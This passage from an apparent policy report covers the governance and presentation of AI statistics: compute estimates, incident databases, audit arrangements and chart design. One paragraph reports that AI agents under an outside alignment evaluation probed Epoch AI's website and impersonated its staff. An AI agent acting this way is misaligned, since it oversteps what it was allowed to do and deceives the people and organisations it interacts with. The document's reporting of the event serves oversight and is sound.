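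This would be harder for companies to do if they had to publish an interval and the probability of exceeding the threshold. A reader who saw "1.97, with a 45% chance of exceeding 2" (an invented probability) would see that the margin was slim. Regulators can also use several indicators that are hard to manipulate all at once, such as compute, electricity use and benchmark results from an outside tester.

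The figures most vulnerable to manipulation are those that might become the baseline for a future limit. Anthropic proposed its three measures during a debate about slowing AI development, and expects its own numbers to shift if companies coordinate. If an agreement later required each company to cut its research compute by a fifth, a company that had overstated its starting figure would have to give up less of its actual compute. The parties should therefore have the baseline audited before they agree on the size of the cut.

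### Protecting the data

People can also distort a database from outside. Editors at the AI Incident Database should catch most invented reports, but a campaign of true reports would be harder to handle. If a company's rivals submitted every small failure of its products and none of their own, each entry could be correct while the comparison between companies was badly skewed. The database publishes the number of submissions from each contributor, which helps users notice this. The OECD's monitor is automated, so it could record false stories planted in several news outlets as an incident without anyone reading them.

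AI agents are a newer threat. Epoch AI's incident report *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, published on 13 November 2026, describes three events in October in which agents probed the organization's website and impersonated staff. The events took place during an outside evaluation of AI alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend, and involved a company called Trajectory Labs. According to the report, the agents accessed no private data.

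Epoch already publishes most of its data, so an intruder who quietly changed a few compute estimates would do more harm than one who copied the whole file. The altered values could spread to other sites before anyone noticed. Someone could also tamper with the data without breaking in, by posing as a colleague and asking for a "correction". Maintainers can guard against tampering by confirming such requests through a second channel, requiring two people to approve important changes, and comparing the live file with a frozen copy held elsewhere.

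A security breach could do more harm at an evaluator, since companies trust evaluators with secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. It treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. Giving more evaluators access to company data would make their findings more reliable, but it would also create more places from which the data could leak.

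### Five possible operators

No existing type of organisation is independent, has access to company data, and works fast enough to keep up with AI. The ratings below are judgements about typical cases.

| Operator | Independence | Access | Speed | Cost | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Depends on its donors and clients | Public evidence and voluntary disclosure | Days | Low | Weak, because grants end |
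| University | Good, but researchers move to companies | Public evidence and voluntary disclosure | Months to a year | Low | Depends on a few people |
| Intergovernmental body | Good towards companies, weaker towards member states | Whatever members and companies share | Slow to agree on methods | Moderate | Strong |
| Statistical office | Strong where the law protects it | Can compel firms in its own country | Slow to start, then regular | High | Very strong |
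| Mandatory disclosure with audit | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Companies' internal records | Quarterly or yearly | High, mostly for companies | Lasts as long as the law |

Nonprofits have the best record so far. Epoch AI adds models almost daily, and its specialists can estimate figures that companies refuse to disclose. A slower organisation's data would always be a generation of models behind. But relying on nonprofits is risky because the companies they measure are also among the few organisations with the money and motive to hire them, as FrontierMath showed. A nonprofit may also have to stop updating its data when a large donor changes priorities.

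Universities depend less on companies' money, and their researchers build careers on publishing methods that others can criticise. The Transparency Index team shows companies their scores and lets them object, which catches mistakes without giving them a veto. But the 2025 edition took a year, which is too long for data on models that may be obsolete by then. One team member joined Google in October 2025. The team had already finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions, but such conflicts will keep arising in any small field where companies hire the people who grade them.

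An intergovernmental body is the best choice for setting definitions. If the OECD's members accept one meaning of "incident", the figures that national regulators collect can be added together. Such a body is a worse choice for ranking countries, because the governments it ranks also fund it, sit on its board, and can press it to change the results. World Bank staff changed China's data under that kind of pressure. An intergovernmental body also cannot make a company answer its questions.

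Statistical offices could use their legal powers to obtain figures that no one else can. A developer might give an office its exact training compute if competitors would never see it. But there are so few large developers that the duty of confidentiality might prevent the office from publishing even a total. Most of the leading developers are American, so an office elsewhere could measure how local firms use AI but would have little power over the companies that build it.

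Mandatory disclosure has the strongest evidence in its favour. Anthropic's prospectus, which securities law required, listed about six times the purchase commitments that an outside analyst had found by adding up disclosed deals. More careful curation would not have closed that gap. However, accountants have long-established standards for auditing revenue and contracts, while nobody has comparable standards for measuring how much research AI performs or how well people supervise it. A law passed now could sensibly require audited figures for compute, users and serious incidents, but an audit of "oversight" would mostly confirm that the company had followed its own definition. Legal requirements also become outdated quickly, and governments can revoke them, as happened with President Biden's executive order on AI. Most existing incident-reporting rules do not require anyone to publish the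 reports.

The most practical arrangement is to divide the work between governments and a nonprofit or university. Governments would require developers to report a short list of quantities, and auditors appointed by the regulator would check them. The nonprofit or university would publish the database, estimate what the law does not cover, and label which figures had passed an audit. The audited figures would also show how far off its estimates had been. Governments could adopt the OECD's definitions so that reports from different countries could be compared.

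Legislation will take years, but maintainers can improve their own governance now. They can list every funder and client next to the data, including any model developer that pays for related work. They can turn down contracts that hide a sponsor or let it control the results. An outside panel could check a random sample of records each year and publish its findings without anyone's approval. Maintainers can also arrange in advance for a university library or another archive to take over the files, so that the existing data would stay available if the loss of a grant stopped the updates.

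## How should the figures be shown so that readers are not misled?

Most people see a database's figures only in a sentence or chart that somebody else has copied, and each copy can lose a warning that came with the original. The AI Incident Database's total for 2025 is a useful example because its copies are easy to compare.

### From the database to "up 55%"

The database's definition of an incident begins with "an alleged harm or near harm event", as Mengesha and colleagues quote it. Atherton calls the entries "a snapshot of what has been reported in the public record" and mentions his searches for older cases. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports Atherton's view that growing media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise in reported incidents.

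Stanford HAI published the total of 362 incidents in April 2026, in *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The chapter text warns that coverage is skewed towards English-language media, and a footnote adds that past totals change. Neither warning appears in the chapter's list of highlights or in the landing page's chart description, which says that incidents "increased sharply" to a record.

Our World in Data then restored some of what the highlights had dropped. Its notes mention undercounting, limited coverage in some regions and changing totals. They also describe the database better than the previous version did. That version, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), called the incidents cases of "ethical misuse of AI" and did not mention near-harm.

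Among news sites, AI News (2026) and ComplexDiscovery kept the word "documented" and named the database. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributed the rise to wider use of AI, only one of the possible causes. Shadow AI Watch expressed the two totals as a 55% rise. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* introduced the same percentage with the claim that "the real-world consequences are mounting".

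| Warning | AIID's editors | AI Index chapter | AI Index highlights | Our World in Data | AI News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These are reported or documented cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near-harm counts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Some regions get less coverage | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Past totals change | Yes | Footnote | No | Yes | No |
| Media attention and editors' searches affect the trend | Yes | No | No | No | No |

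People kept the word "documented" because it was part of the phrase they copied, and they mostly left out the warnings in notes and footnotes. These are only a few articles, but they suggest that a publisher should put the most important warning in the name of the quantity.

The warning that matters most for a trend was dropped first. Those that remain are mostly about undercounting, and they can make a rising line look even more alarming. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on AI safety testing, calls the totals "severe underestimates" and treats their rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. But if the database misses a smaller share of incidents each year, the recorded total rises faster than the actual number of incidents.

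The 55% rise is calculated correctly, but using a different count for 2024 can easily make it look wrong. In July 2025, The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) found 265 incidents for 2024, compared with 233 in Stanford HAI's report. Starting from 265 reduces the rise to 37%, but that comparison is unfair because the 265 includes more late entries.

A fairer comparison uses totals counted about the same length of time after each year ended. Atherton lists 41 incidents from 2025 among the entries added between May and July 2026. Another 33 were added between February and April, and Stanford HAI may already have counted some of those. If the editors removed no incidents, the total for 2025 was between 403 and 436 at the end of July 2026. That is 52–65% above the 265 recorded for 2024 a year earlier. The database's count did rise by more than half, but reading it as a measure of danger is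 a mistake.

### How readers respond to ranges and scales

Publishers often leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read a short text with a figure on a subject such as migration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

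In a study of 10,519 people in several countries, John Kerr and colleagues also found that showing a numerical range around COVID-19 statistics slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023).

These results support printing Epoch AI's numerical ranges alongside its verbal labels, such as "Speculative". They are weaker evidence about how readers would react to the ranges themselves. An official unemployment figure may be uncertain by a few per cent, while a Speculative compute estimate covers a thousandfold range. Readers may well trust the compute estimate less, which would be justified.

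Scales can have much larger effects. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of COVID-19 deaths. Half saw a linear axis, where equal distances represent equal numbers of deaths, and the others saw a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made worse forecasts, predicting an average of about 71,000 deaths by the following week, compared with 63,000 in the linear group and 56,000 in the researchers' statistical forecast.

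The two groups also preferred different policies, but that finding is less certain. Semra Sevi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Canada and stated the result in the title of their 2020 paper, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*.

Logarithmic axes can also help when readers need to extend an exponential trend. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Lorenzo Ciccione and colleagues asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, and a logarithmic axis, on which exponential growth becomes a straight line, reduced the error. Romano and colleagues set a different task, asking about the number of deaths in a week, which a linear axis shows directly.

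No comparable experiment with AI charts appears to exist, so applying these results to AI involves some guesswork. People had seen COVID-19 charts almost daily, but most have never seen a chart of training compute. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing each random half of a survey panel a different version of Epoch AI's compute chart, then asking how much larger the latest model is than one from three years earlier.

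### Choosing an axis

Training compute almost has to be plotted on a logarithmic axis. On a linear chart ten centimetres tall that ends at 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would sit a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom. A logarithmic axis keeps it visible and shows growth at a constant percentage rate as a straight line. A sentence on the chart, such as "Each gridline is ten times the one below", is probably the best remedy for the confusion that Romano and colleagues found. A second, linear chart of the last two or three years would show how much of the total is recent.

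Incident counts of 149 in 2023 and 362 in 2025 fit easily on a linear axis that starts at zero, so they don't need a logarithmic one. Amounts that people must supply or pay for, such as electricity or money, should also be on a linear axis when the reader has to plan for the total. A grid operator needs to know how many power stations to build, but a logarithmic chart can make the last doubling of demand look no bigger than the first, even though it adds more.

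Logarithmic axes also make uncertainty look smaller. On a chart running from 10^17 to 10^27 FLOP, the band around a Speculative estimate takes up only 30% of the height. Readers could mistake that for a moderate error, so the label should give the range in numbers as well.

### Marking what is uncertain or unfinished

| What readers need to know | How to show it | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
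| Which values are estimates | Solid points for reported values, hollow ones for estimates, crosses for imputed values | Epoch AI's compute charts |
| How far off they may be | An interval on each point, with a note of what it covers | Compute estimates and capability scores |
| Where the method changed | A gap in the line and a dated note | The OECD's incident series at November 2024 |
| Where the data end | A dashed line for the projection, with the date of the forecast | Epoch AI's forecast of models above 10^26 FLOP |
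| Which periods are incomplete | A paler bar and the date of the count | The latest year of any incident series |

Intervals need a note saying what they show, because readers can mistake one kind for another. Jake Hofman and colleagues found in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (2020) that people overestimated a treatment's benefit when the chart showed the uncertainty in an average instead of the spread of individual results. A band showing the uncertainty in an AI trend line can mislead in the same way, because it can be narrow even if individual models vary widely. A reader who wants to know how good the next model will be needs a wider band that shows this variation.

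A projection should stay visible, labeled with its original date, even after new data arrive. If a publisher replaces the projection every few months and deletes the old one, readers cannot see how accurate earlier forecasts were.

A simple label can show that a period is incomplete. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, the bar for 2026 has an asterisk and the note "2026 to 17 Nov 2026", and the date of the last search for new cases is at the top of the page. The line "An attack nobody wrote up is not here" appears under the figures, where a journalist would find it hard to miss.

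A publisher can also estimate how many entries for recent events are still to come. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does this with nowcasting, a method from epidemiology that estimates the usual delay between an event and its report, then scales up recent counts accordingly. The paper's model also uses Google Trends to help separate changes in risk from changes in public attention.

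A crude version of nowcasting would have worked well for the AIID. Its total for 2024 grew 14%, from the 233 that Stanford HAI published to 265 by July 2025. Applying the same increase to the 362 for 2025 gives about 412 by July 2026, which is within the range of 403 to 436 calculated above. One success is weak evidence for the method, which would fail if the editors began searching much more or much less for old cases. But the label "likely to rise about 14% by July" would have been far more useful than a general warning that totals may change.

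The axis title should also name any denominator, so that readers know whether the chart shows a count or a share. Incidents in the OECD's monitor have risen in number but fallen as a share of AI news, so accurate charts of the two measures can slope in opposite directions.

### Two headlines rewritten

Tom's Hardware summarised the previous AI Index under the headline *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year*. The 56% was the increase in the AI Incident Database's count, from 149 for 2023 to 233 for 2024. The headline presented a rise in recorded incidents as a rise in actual incidents, and it called them all "harmful" even though the count includes near-misses.

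The compute example is an invented headline based on a real finding. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition reported that the training compute of notable AI models was doubling about every five months. Someone could easily shorten this to a claim about AI's computing power in general, which would suggest to readers that it was about chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling more slowly, about every nine months.

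| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Harmful incidents rise 56% in last year | Database lists 56% more AI incidents for 2024 |
| AI computing power doubles every five months | Notable AI models' estimated training compute doubled every five months |

Both new versions are only a few words longer, but neither has room for everything, so the first sentence of the article should add the next most important point. For incidents, it should say that news coverage and editors' searches affect the count. For compute, it should say that outsiders estimated many of the values and overestimated at least one large developer's compute.

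### Which decisions a figure can support

Officials often object that a figure with many caveats does not help them make a decision. They have a point, because an official cannot tell from a long list of warnings which ones matter for the decision at hand, and anyone who dislikes a finding can use the list to dismiss it.

But how accurate a figure needs to be depends on the decision. For example, a model with a Speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP very probably exceeds the EU's threshold but has only an even chance of exceeding California's. The estimate therefore gives a European official good reason to ask the developer about its legal duties, but it is almost no help to a Californian official trying to work out whether the model exceeds the state's threshold.

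Publishers could attach a short statement of this kind to each of their main figures.

| Figure | Good enough for | Not good enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 362 AIID incidents for 2025 | Finding cases to study and showing that a type of harm occurs | Judging whether AI became more dangerous |
| A Speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP | Asking a developer whether the EU's threshold applies | Accusing it of ignoring a law with a 10^26 threshold |
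| A 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 | Putting both on a shortlist | Choosing Astra without testing either |
| Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion in July 2026 | Judging the company's size that month | Stating its revenue for 2026 |
| A forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Preparing a regulator for anything from 10 to 80 | Hiring staff for exactly 30 |

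Maintainers cannot foresee every use, and some journalists will ignore the statement. But it is less likely to be ignored than a footnote if it appears inside the chart image, where a screenshot will include it. It should also have its own field in the data file, so that sites such as Our World in Data can display it automatically.
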